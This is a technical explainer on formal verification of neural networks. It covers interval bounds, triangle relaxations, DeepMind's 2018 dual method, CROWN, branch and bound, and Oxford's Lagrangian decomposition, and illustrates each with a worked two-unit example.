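# From DeepMind's dual verification methods to later branch-and-bound verifiers: what carried over

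## What does a neural network verifier prove, and what is a dual bound?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Ordinary testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs and counts the mistakes. A verifier uses the network's weights and a description of the region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs, to try to prove that none of them leads to a forbidden output. In the best-studied case, the network classifies images, the region contains every image that differs from a given picture by at most a small amount per pixel, and the verifier tries to prove that the label never changes. Verifiers are also used on networks designed for machinery. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system always report "clear of conflict"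 when the other aircraft is far enough away.

An attack that fails to find a misclassified input does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an eight with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the pixels to make a wrong label more likely, and repeated the attack from 10 random starting points. The network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify it as a two.

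Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford built verifiers using dual bounds, a long-established technique from optimisation theory. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's 2021 competition, came from a separate American group and also relies on Lagrange multipliers. To judge how much of this similarity comes from the DeepMind and Oxford work, we first need to know which techniques were already in common use.

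### Verification as a minimum

From here on, a property is a statement that f(x) > 0 for every x in a region C. A classifier fits this form if we add a last layer that subtracts a rival label's score from the correct label's score. The output f is then the margin by which the correct label beats the rival. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that extra layers can also encode any "and" or "or" combination of linear inequalities, so a single number f is enough.

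Verification now amounts to finding the sign of the minimum of f over C. If the minimum is positive, the property is true. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. (DeepMind's papers mostly maximise the violation of the property and bound it from above, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

The difficulty comes from the activation function. Most networks in this literature alternate linear layers with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Without ReLUs, the network would be one linear function, and linear programming would find its minimum over a box or polytope in polynomial time. With them, the network is piecewise linear and in general non-convex, so a gradient method can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units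 to consider.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that nobody should expect an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their proof had gaps, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out. The argument encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network, and so it needs a component that forces a real-valued input to behave like "true" or "false". The original component excluded nothing: for every input between 0 and 1 its output fell inside the allowed range. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues mended the same gap in another way in an extended version.)

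The other half of Sälzer and Lange's repair, which is more useful for understanding verifiers, changes the certificate from the counterexample itself to a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, every unit is linear, and a linear program can check whether a matching counterexample exists. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the hardness comes from the ReLUs alone. One hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof of hardness for deep networks only four units wide.

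*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three answers a verifier can return, "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and calls a verifier sound if the property is true whenever it returns "holds". An incomplete verifier is sound and usually fast, but may return "unknown" on a true property. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or refutes every property. Nearly every complete verifier discussed below repeatedly calls an incomplete one as a subroutine.

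### Interval bounds and the triangle

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show all the main ideas:

f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

Its exact minimum is easy to find by hand. Below x = −0.5, both ReLUs are zero and f is 0.6. Between −0.5 and 0, only the second is active, and f falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Above 0, both are active, their slopes cancel, and f stays at 0.1. The minimum is therefore 0.1, so the property f(x) > 0 is true. A verifier has to prove this without drawing the graph, using a method that also works with thousands of units.

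Interval arithmetic is the such method that needs the least computation. If each input to a layer lies in a known interval, we can compute an interval that contains each of the layer's weighted sums. For a layer z = Wx + b, let c be the vector of interval centres and r the vector of half-widths. The new centres are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

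In the example, the first hidden unit receives z₁ = x, which lies in [−1, 1], and the second receives z₂ = x + 0.5, which lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. These lower and upper limits on the hidden units' inputs are called intermediate bounds and written l and u. After clipping, the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the second a value between 0 and 1.5. The worst combination gives f ≥ 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same x. It combines an output of 0 from the first unit, which requires x ≤ 0, with an output of 1.5 from the second, which requires x = 1.

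Intermediate bounds are still useful because they show which ReLUs are linear over the whole region and therefore easy to handle. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Only a unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, and both units in the example are.

For an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the kinked graph with three linear inequalities:

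- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two are the ReLU's two linear pieces. The third is the straight line joining the ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, so this is called the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after Ehlers's tool. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex description of that one unit can be tighter. However, wider intermediate bounds make the triangle larger.

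Replacing the ReLUs with triangles turns verification into a linear program. In the example, the objective is lowest when the first output a₁ is as small as its triangle allows, which is max(0, x), and the second output a₂ is as large as its triangle allows, which is 0.75(x + 1). The objective is then 0.6 + max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1), which has its minimum of −0.15 at x = 0. At that point the true second output is 0.5 but the triangle permits 0.75, and this difference of 0.25 equals the gap between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

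The linear program gives a much tighter bound than intervals but still fails to prove a true property. A better solver would not help, since −0.15 is the program's exact optimum. The bound is loose because the program relaxes each unit separately. Minimizing a linear objective over the convex hull of all the combinations of unit values the network can produce would give the true minimum, but computing that hull is as hard as the original problem.

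Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much tightness the unit-by-unit approach loses on real image classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxations exactly. The smallest perturbation that an attack could find was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the size that relaxations could certify as safe, and exact solutions improved only slightly on faster approximations. The attacks may account for some of that gap, since they can miss the smallest harmful perturbation. Even so, the result suggests that solving the same relaxation more exactly would not help much.

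The other problem is computation time. A relaxation needs intermediate bounds for every hidden unit, and computing each one is itself a small verification problem. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, note that this step can easily become the bottleneck. Verifiers therefore usually compute intermediate bounds with a fast method and use the slower relaxation only for the final output.

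### Dual bounds

A linear programming solver that stops early may not give a usable lower bound. Suppose it moves through points that satisfy the triangle constraints and stops at x = −1 with both outputs at zero. The objective there is 0.6, which is above even the true minimum, so it isn't a lower bound on f. Duality instead bounds the minimum from below.

Take any problem of the form "minimise F(v) subject to g(v) = 0". Drop the constraint, and add to the objective a charge μ·g(v) for breaking it. The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier. Now define

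q(μ) = the minimum over v of F(v) + μ·g(v).

Every v that satisfies the original constraint is still allowed, and its penalty term is zero, so its objective value is unchanged. The minimum q(μ) is taken over at least these v, so it cannot exceed the true minimum. This result is called weak duality, and it does not require convexity or a well-chosen μ. An equality constraint allows any μ, but an inequality g(v) ≤ 0 requires μ ≥ 0, because a negative μ could penalize a v that satisfies the constraint.

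In the example, give the two hidden units separate inputs z₁ and z₂ and keep the link between them as a constraint, z₂ − z₁ − 0.5 = 0. Moving this constraint into the objective gives

q(μ) = 0.6 − 0.5μ + min[ReLU(z₁) − μz₁] + min[μz₂ − ReLU(z₂)],

with z₁ in [−1, 1] and z₂ in [−0.5, 1.5]. The two minimisations no longer have anything to do with each other. Each concerns a function of one variable made of two straight pieces, so it is enough to check the two ends and the kink.

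| Multiplier μ | Dual bound q(μ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −2.4 |

Every number in the right-hand column, including the last, is a correct lower bound on f. At μ = 0 there is no penalty for breaking the link, so the result is the interval bound again. The best choice, μ = 0.75, gives −0.15, the same bound as the linear program. Salman and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For ReLUs and most other common activations, the best Lagrangian dual bound on the original non-convex problem equals the optimum of the program that takes the convex hull of each unit separately. Dual methods of this kind therefore differ in how fast they approach the triangle bound, and they need another technique to get past it.

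Finding a good μ is a well-behaved optimisation problem. The function q is a minimum of functions that are linear in μ, so it is concave for any network. It has kinks, so the usual method is supergradient ascent, which extends gradient ascent to such functions. Each step's direction depends on how the current minimisers violate the constraint. At μ = 0.5 the minimisers are z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1.5, but the constraint requires z₂ = 0.5. The violation is 1, so q rises with slope 1 and μ should increase. Beyond μ = 0.75 the second minimiser jumps to z₂ = −0.5, the violation changes sign, and the method decreases μ.

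Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, call their method "anytime" because one can interrupt the ascent after any step and keep the current value as a valid bound. A verifier that only needs to prove f > 0 can stop as soon as q turns positive. In the example, q never turns positive, so the answer remains "unknown".

### Branch and bound

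The remaining slack comes from unstable ReLUs, and a complete verifier removes it by treating their active and inactive cases separately. Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems, starting with the original problem. The verifier takes one subproblem at a time and computes a lower bound on its minimum, using a relaxation or a dual method. It also runs the network on an input from the region, because any value of f there is an upper bound on the minimum over the region. If the lower bound is positive, the subproblem needs no further work. If the network's output is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier chooses an unstable ReLU and adds two subproblems to the list, one with the split constraint z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The chosen unit is linear in each, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The property is proved when the list is empty.

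The loop always finishes in principle, because a subproblem with every unstable ReLU split is an ordinary linear program, which a bounding method that respects the split constraints can solve exactly. In the worst case, this takes 2ⁿ subproblems. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, two methods from the formal-methods community that look quite different, are both instances of this loop that bound and split differently. The loop can also split the input region instead of a ReLU, which works well when the network has few inputs.

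In the example, one split is enough if it is on the second ReLU. Where x + 0.5 ≥ 0, that ReLU outputs x + 0.5, so f = 0.1 − x + a₁. Since a₁ ≥ x, f is at least 0.1. Where x + 0.5 < 0, the ReLU outputs zero and f is at least 0.6. Both lower bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

Splitting the first ReLU instead helps only if the verifier also recomputes the intermediate bounds. With the old ones, the second unit's triangle relaxation is as loose as before, and the bound stays at −0.15 in both halves. If the verifier recomputes them inside each half, the second unit's input range shrinks to [0.5, 1.5] in one half and [−0.5, 0.5] in the other, and both bounds rise to 0.1. Verifiers differ in which ReLU they split, which is decided by the branching rule, and in how often they recompute the intermediate bounds. The choice of bounding method also matters, because a hard property can require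 a great many bounds, one for every subproblem.

Three groups worked on these parts in overlapping years. DeepMind published its dual method and its study of interval bounds in 2018. The Oxford group OVAL presented its branch-and-bound framework in 2018, expanded it and introduced Lagrangian decomposition in 2020, and presented its complete verifier, BaDNB, in 2021. The CROWN group, named after its 2018 method for passing linear bounds backward through a network, published *Fast and Complete* (2020) and then β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed at Columbia, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern and UCLA. DeepMind and Oxford shared researchers from the start. Rudy Bunel co-wrote DeepMind's interval paper, and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind co-wrote both the 2020 framework paper and the 2021 BaDNB paper.

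## What was DeepMind's dual method of 2018?

The dual function in the small example above needed only one multiplier, because both hidden units take the same input and a single equation linked them. Deeper networks need more, and the method that Dvijotham and colleagues published at DeepMind uses a separate multiplier for every weighted sum and every activation in the network.

### The dual function

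Write a₀ for the network's input x. Layer l computes the weighted sums zₗ = Wₗaₗ + bₗ and then applies an activation function, aₗ₊₁ = h(zₗ). After k such layers the output is f = c·aₖ + d. The method treats every z and every a as a free variable that only has to stay within its intermediate bounds, and it moves both sets of equations into the objective:

q(μ, λ) = min [ c·aₖ + d + Σ μₗ·(zₗ − Wₗaₗ − bₗ) + Σ λₗ·(aₗ₊₁ − h(zₗ)) ]

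The multipliers μ weight the errors in the linear layers, and the multipliers λ weight the errors in the activations. Salman and colleagues give the formula in this form, for a minimization problem. All the constraints are equalities, so μ and λ can take any real values.

Once μ and λ are fixed, no term in the objective links two variables, and each can be minimised separately:

- The input x appears in the linear term −(W₀ᵀμ₀)·x, which is easy to minimise over a box.
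- Each hidden output a also appears only linearly. It goes to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative.
- Each hidden input z contributes μz − λh(z), a function of one variable on the interval [l, u].

Only these one-variable problems now contain the network's non-linearity. For a ReLU, each can be solved by comparing the values at l, 0 and u. For a sigmoid σ, the optimum is at one of the two ends of the interval or at one of at most two points inside it, where σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2. If an activation has no such formula, the method can cut the interval into short pieces and bound the function on each.

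In the example network, μ and λ have two entries each. With all four at zero, the bound is the interval bound of −0.9. At μ = (−0.75, 0.75) and λ = (−1, 1), it is −0.15, which is the best possible value and equals the optimum of the triangle linear program. But if we keep that μ and set λ = (0, 0), the bound falls to −2.4, far below the interval bound, which takes less work to compute. It falls this far because the minimisers give the first unit an input of 1 and an output of 0, and the second an input of −0.5 and an output of 1.5. Neither pair lies on the ReLU's graph, and with λ at zero there is no penalty for that.

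Supergradient ascent corrects this quickly. The violations a − ReLU(z) are −1 and 1.5, so λ moves in the direction (−1, 1.5). A step of two-thirds in that direction, with μ held fixed, raises the bound from −2.4 to about −0.23. Still, the two sets of multipliers have to suit each other, and a poor combination can waste many steps. (The Oxford group later proved that its Lagrangian decomposition dominates this dual.)

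### What the method can verify

Much of the 2018 paper is about extending verification to more kinds of networks. Most earlier verifiers required piecewise linear networks, but this method works with any activation function whose one-variable problem it can solve or bound, including tanh and sigmoid. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, involves several variables at once, so the method considers each value in turn as the possible maximum.

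The input region can also be any bounded set over which a linear function is easy to optimise, even a non-convex one. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by a limited amount. Ranking the pixels by how much each could change the linear term and taking the top k gives the minimum over that set. The method accepts any finite list of linear inequalities on the output and checks them one at a time. Besides robustness, this covers monotonicity, the requirement that the output never falls when an input rises.

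The method first computes intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic. It can then tighten the bounds on a hidden unit by treating that unit as the network's output and running the same dual ascent on it. A verifier can do this briefly for each hidden unit, then rerun the final problem with the tighter bounds.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the best dual bound equals the optimum of the triangle linear program, a result that Salman and colleagues later generalized. The method therefore went beyond earlier work mainly by handling other activations and other kinds of region.

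Two further theorems in the paper cover cases where verification is exact or nearly exact. Both assume a single hidden layer, a smooth activation and a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. If ε is small compared with the gradient at the original input, a simple iteration converges to the true worst case. Each step computes the gradient at the current point, then moves a distance ε from the original input in the direction of that gradient. For larger ε, a quadratic approximation gives a problem that semidefinite programming (an extension of linear programming to matrices) can solve exactly, with an approximation error of at most a constant times ε³. These algorithms are separate from the Lagrangian dual, and according to the paper, their assumptions exclude most practical situations.

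### The experiments

Since the method cannot beat the triangle program on ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated on tanh and sigmoid classifiers. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They bounded the share of test images for which some permitted perturbation changes the label, using the dual method for the upper bound and an attack for the lower bound. Each method had 300 seconds for each pairing of an image with a wrong label.

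For perturbations of up to about two brightness levels out of 256, the upper and lower bounds were nearly equal. The competing method, a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. It was a weak baseline because it could not handle networks with more than one hidden layer.

The team also verified networks trained with other researchers' methods for resisting attacks. They reported what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, though they described the model's quality as "rather poor". On MNIST, they acknowledged that the methods of Raghunathan and of Wong and Kolter (described below) had certified much larger perturbations, of about 26 brightness levels. Those results came from networks trained specifically to make the certificate succeed, whereas the dual method makes no assumption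 about training.

Two other experiments tested properties that cannot be reduced to a single margin. In one, a classifier read the commit history of a GitHub repository and predicted whether it would pass 40 commits within 250 days. An adversary could alter the input features by up to 3% at each time step. The dual bounds were used to identify which predictions the adversary could force at each step, and dynamic programming was used to find the largest number of switches between predictions. In the other experiment, an attacker divided one perturbation budget between two digit images to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. The verified limit on that error was close to the error an actual attack achieved. DeepMind released code for the dual method under the name deep-verify.

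### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter (2017) had already applied duality to this problem in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, where they took the dual of the triangle linear program. DeepMind's paper cites their work and explains how its own dual differs.

Wong and Kolter found that they could generate valid dual solutions with a pass much like backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training. The pass starts from −c at the output and multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer in turn. It sets the value to zero at an inactive ReLU and leaves it unchanged at an active one. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l) and a negative one by α, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Every choice of α gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) everywhere instead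 of searching for the best choice, so one backward pass yields the bound. They computed the intermediate bounds in the same way, layer by layer.

Wong and Kolter wanted a bound fast enough to use during training. By training a network to improve its own bound, they obtained an MNIST classifier with a provable error rate below 5.8% against any perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

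Dvijotham and colleagues objected that Wong and Kolter's formulation turns a convex dual problem into a non-convex one, while their own stays convex and puts no constraints on the multipliers. The objection is correct but had little effect on Wong and Kolter's work, because they fixed α and never solved the optimisation problem. It matters for improving α, which the CROWN group later did.

### CROWN

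Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) describe a similar calculation, the CROWN algorithm, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, without mentioning duality. They enclose each activation between two straight lines, then work backward from the output, replacing each activation with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative. This gives a single linear function of x that lies below f over the whole region, and its minimum over a box has a simple formula.

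For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line passes through zero with a slope s between 0 and 1. In the example, the first ReLU has a positive coefficient and the second a negative one, so

f(x) ≥ 0.6 + sx − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.15 + (s − 0.75)x.

CROWN sets s = 1 if u ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU's graph. Here u and |l| are both 1, so s = 1 and the bound is −0.4, reached at x = −1. A slope of 0.75 would have removed x from the formula and given a bound of −0.15. The area rule doesn't find this slope because it treats each unit separately, while the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that unit's output. Choosing slopes by optimisation came later, in the work that led to β-CROWN.

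Even the simple rule helped in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, CROWN increased the average certified perturbation size by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but also increased the average time per image from about 9 to 17 seconds on a single processor thread. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan, using tangent lines and chords, so it can be used on the networks where the DeepMind method was most useful. Zhang and colleagues remark that a recent Lagrangian dual method for general activations trades the quality of its bounds against scalability, but they did not include it in their experiments.

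### One family of bounds

Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 how these methods are related. They took the dual of a relaxation that bounds each activation with one upper and one lower line, and chose the dual multipliers by a backward recursion. The recursion starts with λ = −c at the last layer. Multiplying each entry of λ by the slope of the relevant line gives μ for that layer, and multiplying μ by the transposed weights gives λ for the layer before. With these values, all the terms containing hidden outputs cancel.

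The lower slope is the only choice left open. Setting it to u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's bound, and the area rule gives CROWN. DeepPoly, which another group developed from the theory of program analysis, produces the same bounds as CROWN. A propagation method can therefore be understood as evaluating a dual function at one point, chosen by a rule, without any ascent. In the example, we can put the multipliers from the recursion into the 2018 dual and get exactly the bounds that the propagation methods give:

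| Method | μ | λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2018 dual, badly matched multipliers | (−0.75, 0.75) | (0, 0) | −2.4 |
| Wong and Kolter (slope 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.75) | (−1, 1) | −0.4 |
| CROWN (slope 1) | (−1, 0.75) | (−1, 1) | −0.4 |
| 2018 dual, optimum | (−0.75, 0.75) | (−1, 1) | −0.15 |

The 2018 dual may need many ascent steps to beat the reasonable bound that a propagation method gets from one backward pass, so the practical question was whether the gain was worth the extra time. Salman and colleagues' experiments put a limit on that gain for ReLU networks. They solved a linear program for every hidden unit to get the best intermediate bounds that the relaxation allows, then compared the exact optimum of the triangle program with Wong and Kolter's fast bound. No run of the 2018 dual on a ReLU network could beat that optimum.

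One of their networks was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to resist attacks and tested with perturbations of 0.05. With the fast method, the proven upper bound on the network's error under attack was 33.1%. The exact linear program lowered this bound to 23.3%. A mixed-integer solver, which searches over the ReLUs' active and inactive states, lowered it to 11.4% with a limit of one hour per problem. For a network of the same design trained with Wong and Kolter's method and tested at 0.1, the bound was 18.3% with the fast method and 17.2% with the linear program, while the true error under attack was 14.5%.

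Salman and colleagues used the term "convex relaxation barrier" for the limit set by the best unit-by-unit relaxation. These error rates support the barrier's existence, but they leave more room for better optimisation than the team's measurements of perturbation size did. On the first network, the exact program closed almost half the gap between the fast bound and the mixed-integer result. The gain was small mainly for networks that training had already made easy to certify.

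They also listed ways past the barrier, such as splitting unstable ReLUs by branch and bound or using a relaxation that keeps more of the relationships between units. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) took the second approach. It relaxed each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which allows a tighter description than the triangle. Its fast propagation algorithm verified more than any method limited to the triangle could.

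### Learning the multipliers

DeepMind's team also tried to avoid the computation the ascent requires. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) trained a separate neural network to predict good multipliers for each image. A bad prediction loosens the bound but cannot make it false, because this dual does not constrain its multipliers. If it did, the network's approximate answer might not be valid.

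DeepMind's researchers trained the classifier and the multiplier network together, on a loss that combined ordinary classification error with the dual bound on how badly an attack could succeed. On MNIST, with perturbations of 0.1, the provable error under attack was 4.44%, compared with 5.82% for Wong and Kolter's method. The new method matched Wong and Kolter's result after 6 minutes of training, while theirs took 5 hours on a somewhat slower graphics card. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 0.03, the provable error was 73.3%. The researchers again claimed a first, but the classifier also mislabelled 51.4% of unaltered images.

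The paper compares its learned multipliers with a "constant" verifier that always sets the multipliers to zero, which amounts to interval arithmetic. Trained in the same way, the constant verifier had a provable error of 5.00% on MNIST, compared with 4.44% for the best learned multipliers. The corresponding figures were 72.2% and 70.8% on CIFAR-10, and 45.9% and 41.5% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from training the classifier to be verifiable, with a modest improvement from the learned multipliers. Later in 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues dropped the multipliers from training and used interval bounds alone. Salman and colleagues note that this simpler method, with careful tuning, achieved state-of-the-art verified accuracy.

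## What did Lagrangian decomposition add?

The 2018 dual has two multipliers for every hidden unit, and its bound can be very loose when the two are poorly matched. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) halved the number of multipliers. Its dual has the same best value as the 2018 dual, and at any given μ its bound is at least as tight. The method built directly on the earlier one. Most of the team worked at Oxford, but Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli were at DeepMind and had co-written the 2018 paper. In 2021, De Palma and colleagues extended the work by building the complete verifier BaDNB around it.

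Guignard and Kim described Lagrangian decomposition, also known as variable splitting, in 1987, long before neural network verification. It suits problems that would be easy if two groups of constraints did not share variables. The method gives each group its own copy of the shared variables, adds the constraint that the copies must agree, and moves only that constraint into the objective. Because each group then forms a separate problem with all its constraints intact, the best bound from decomposition is in general at least as tight as the best bound from Lagrangian relaxation.

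### Cutting the network into pieces

Bunel and colleagues start from the triangle linear program and cut the network at the inputs of its hidden units. Every hidden input z plays two roles, as the result of one linear layer and as the input to a ReLU. They therefore make two copies of it, zᴬ for the linear layer and zᴮ for the ReLU. In the notation used above for the 2018 dual, the pieces are:

- The first piece contains the input region and the first linear layer, so x lies in C and zᴬ₀ = W₀x + b₀.
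- Each middle piece contains a layer of ReLUs and the linear layer after it. Each pair (zᴮₗ, aₗ₊₁) lies in its triangle, and zᴬₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁aₗ₊₁ + bₗ₊₁.
- The last piece contains the final layer of ReLUs and the output c·aₖ + d.

The only remaining links between pieces are the equations zᴮₗ = zᴬₗ. Moving these into the objective, with one vector of multipliers ρₗ for each layer, gives

q(ρ) = min [ c·aₖ + d + Σ ρₗ·(zᴮₗ − zᴬₗ) ],

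where the minimum is over all values that satisfy the constraints inside the pieces. As with the 2018 dual, every real value of ρ gives a valid lower bound.

The 2018 dual also moves the equation a = ReLU(z) into the objective, so it needs the second set of multipliers, λ. Lagrangian decomposition keeps each ReLU inside its piece as a constraint. For the 6,244-ReLU network in the experiments below, the solver therefore optimises 6,244 multipliers instead of 12,488.

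### Three corners per unit

We evaluate q(ρ) by replacing each zᴬ with the weighted sum that defines it. Each hidden output a then has a single coefficient v in the objective. In the last layer, v is the unit's entry in c. In earlier layers, it is the unit's entry in −Wᵀρ, where W and ρ belong to the next linear layer. Each hidden unit now has its own small problem of minimising ρz + va over the unit's triangle.

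A linear function on a triangle always has a minimum at one of the corners. The corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so an unstable unit contributes

min{ ρl, 0, (ρ + v)u }.

For a stable unit, the triangle shrinks to a line segment, and the solver compares the objective at its two ends. The input x also appears linearly, so it is as easy to handle as in the 2018 dual.

All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph of the ReLU, so Bunel and colleagues would have obtained the same dual function, and no tighter bound, if they had kept the exact ReLU in each piece instead of the triangle.

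In the example network, the outputs of the two hidden units have coefficients 1 and −1, and the dual function is

q(ρ) = 0.6 − 0.5ρ₂ − |ρ₁ + ρ₂| + min{−ρ₁, 0, 1 + ρ₁} + min{−0.5ρ₂, 0, 1.5(ρ₂ − 1)}.

The absolute value comes from the input, which goes to −1 or 1 depending on the sign of ρ₁ + ρ₂. The multipliers that CROWN's backward pass produces for this network are ρ = (−1, 0.75). At that point, the comparison of corners looks like this:

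| Corner | First unit: a − z | Second unit: 0.75z − a |
|---|---|---|
| (l, 0) | 1 | −0.375 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (u, u) | 0 | −0.375 |

The minima are 0 and −0.375, the constant terms come to 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225, and the input contributes −0.25. Together these add up to −0.4, the same as CROWN's bound.

### Why this suits a GPU

Apart from comparing corners, evaluating q takes two kinds of matrix operation. Computing Wᵀρ is the operation that carries gradients backward through a layer in training, and computing Wa + b is the layer's ordinary forward calculation. Bunel and colleagues could therefore build their solvers from the existing layers of PyTorch, a deep-learning library, and run them on a graphics processor.

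Convolutional layers benefit most, because they apply the same few weights across the image. The first layer of the network in the experiments has 768 distinct weights, but as a matrix it has about 12.6 million entries, most of them zero. Standard linear programming solvers usually treat such a layer as a general matrix and gain nothing from the repetition, while deep-learning libraries have special code for convolutions.

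The solver can also compute many bounds at once. Computing intermediate bounds means solving two problems for each unit in a layer, one for the upper bound and one for the lower, and these problems are independent of each other. The solver batches them, as training batches images. Bunel and colleagues report that their code handled several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU, which would be hard to match on CPUs.

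### How the new dual relates to the 2018 dual

With their best multipliers, the two duals give the same bound, so decomposition doesn't improve the optimal bound here, although it can in other problems. By linear programming duality, the best value of q equals the optimum of the triangle program, which is also the best bound that the dual by Dvijotham and colleagues can reach.

The difference appears before the optimum, which is where a verifier usually stops. Bunel and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, if (μ, λ) is any point of the 2018 dual, setting ρ = μ in the new dual gives a bound at least as tight. The argument works one unit at a time. In the 2018 dual, a unit contributes two separate minima:

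- the minimum of (v + λ)a over the possible outputs a
- the minimum of μz − λReLU(z) over the possible inputs z

The new dual replaces those two minima with one, the minimum of μz + vReLU(z) over z. If we set a = ReLU(z) and add the two expressions from the 2018 dual, λ cancels and the sum is exactly μz + vReLU(z). But the 2018 dual minimizes over a and z independently, so the sum of its two minima can never exceed the single minimum.

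The two are equal when λ = −v, because the first expression is then zero for every a, so the best λ for any μ is known without a search. It is −c in the last layer and Wᵀμ in earlier layers, where μ comes from the layer that follows. These equations are half of the recursion behind both CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. The other half computes μ from λ using the slope of a line chosen by a fixed rule, whereas the decomposition leaves μ free for the solver to improve.

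The example shows how much this can matter:

| μ | λ | 2018 dual | Decomposition dual at ρ = μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| (−0.75, 0.75) | (0, 0) | −2.4 | −0.15 |
| (−0.75, 0.75) | (−0.75, 1.375) | −0.71 | −0.15 |
| (−0.75, 0.75) | (−1, 1) | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The third row is a point that the 2018 method can reach in one step from CROWN's bound. At CROWN's multipliers, λ matches μ exactly, so the hidden outputs have zero coefficients and any values for them are equally good minimisers. If the solver picks their upper limits, a step of 0.25 moves μ to its best value but also moves λ away from (−1, 1), and the bound falls from −0.4 to −0.71. The new dual avoids this mismatch because it has no λ.

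De Palma and colleagues describe the new dual as a search over part of the old dual's space that always contains the best point. They acknowledge that Salman and colleagues had already written the 2018 dual with the same extra equations in the appendix of a 2019 paper, but say that paper had not explored this version's advantages for iterative solvers or its connection with Lagrangian decomposition.

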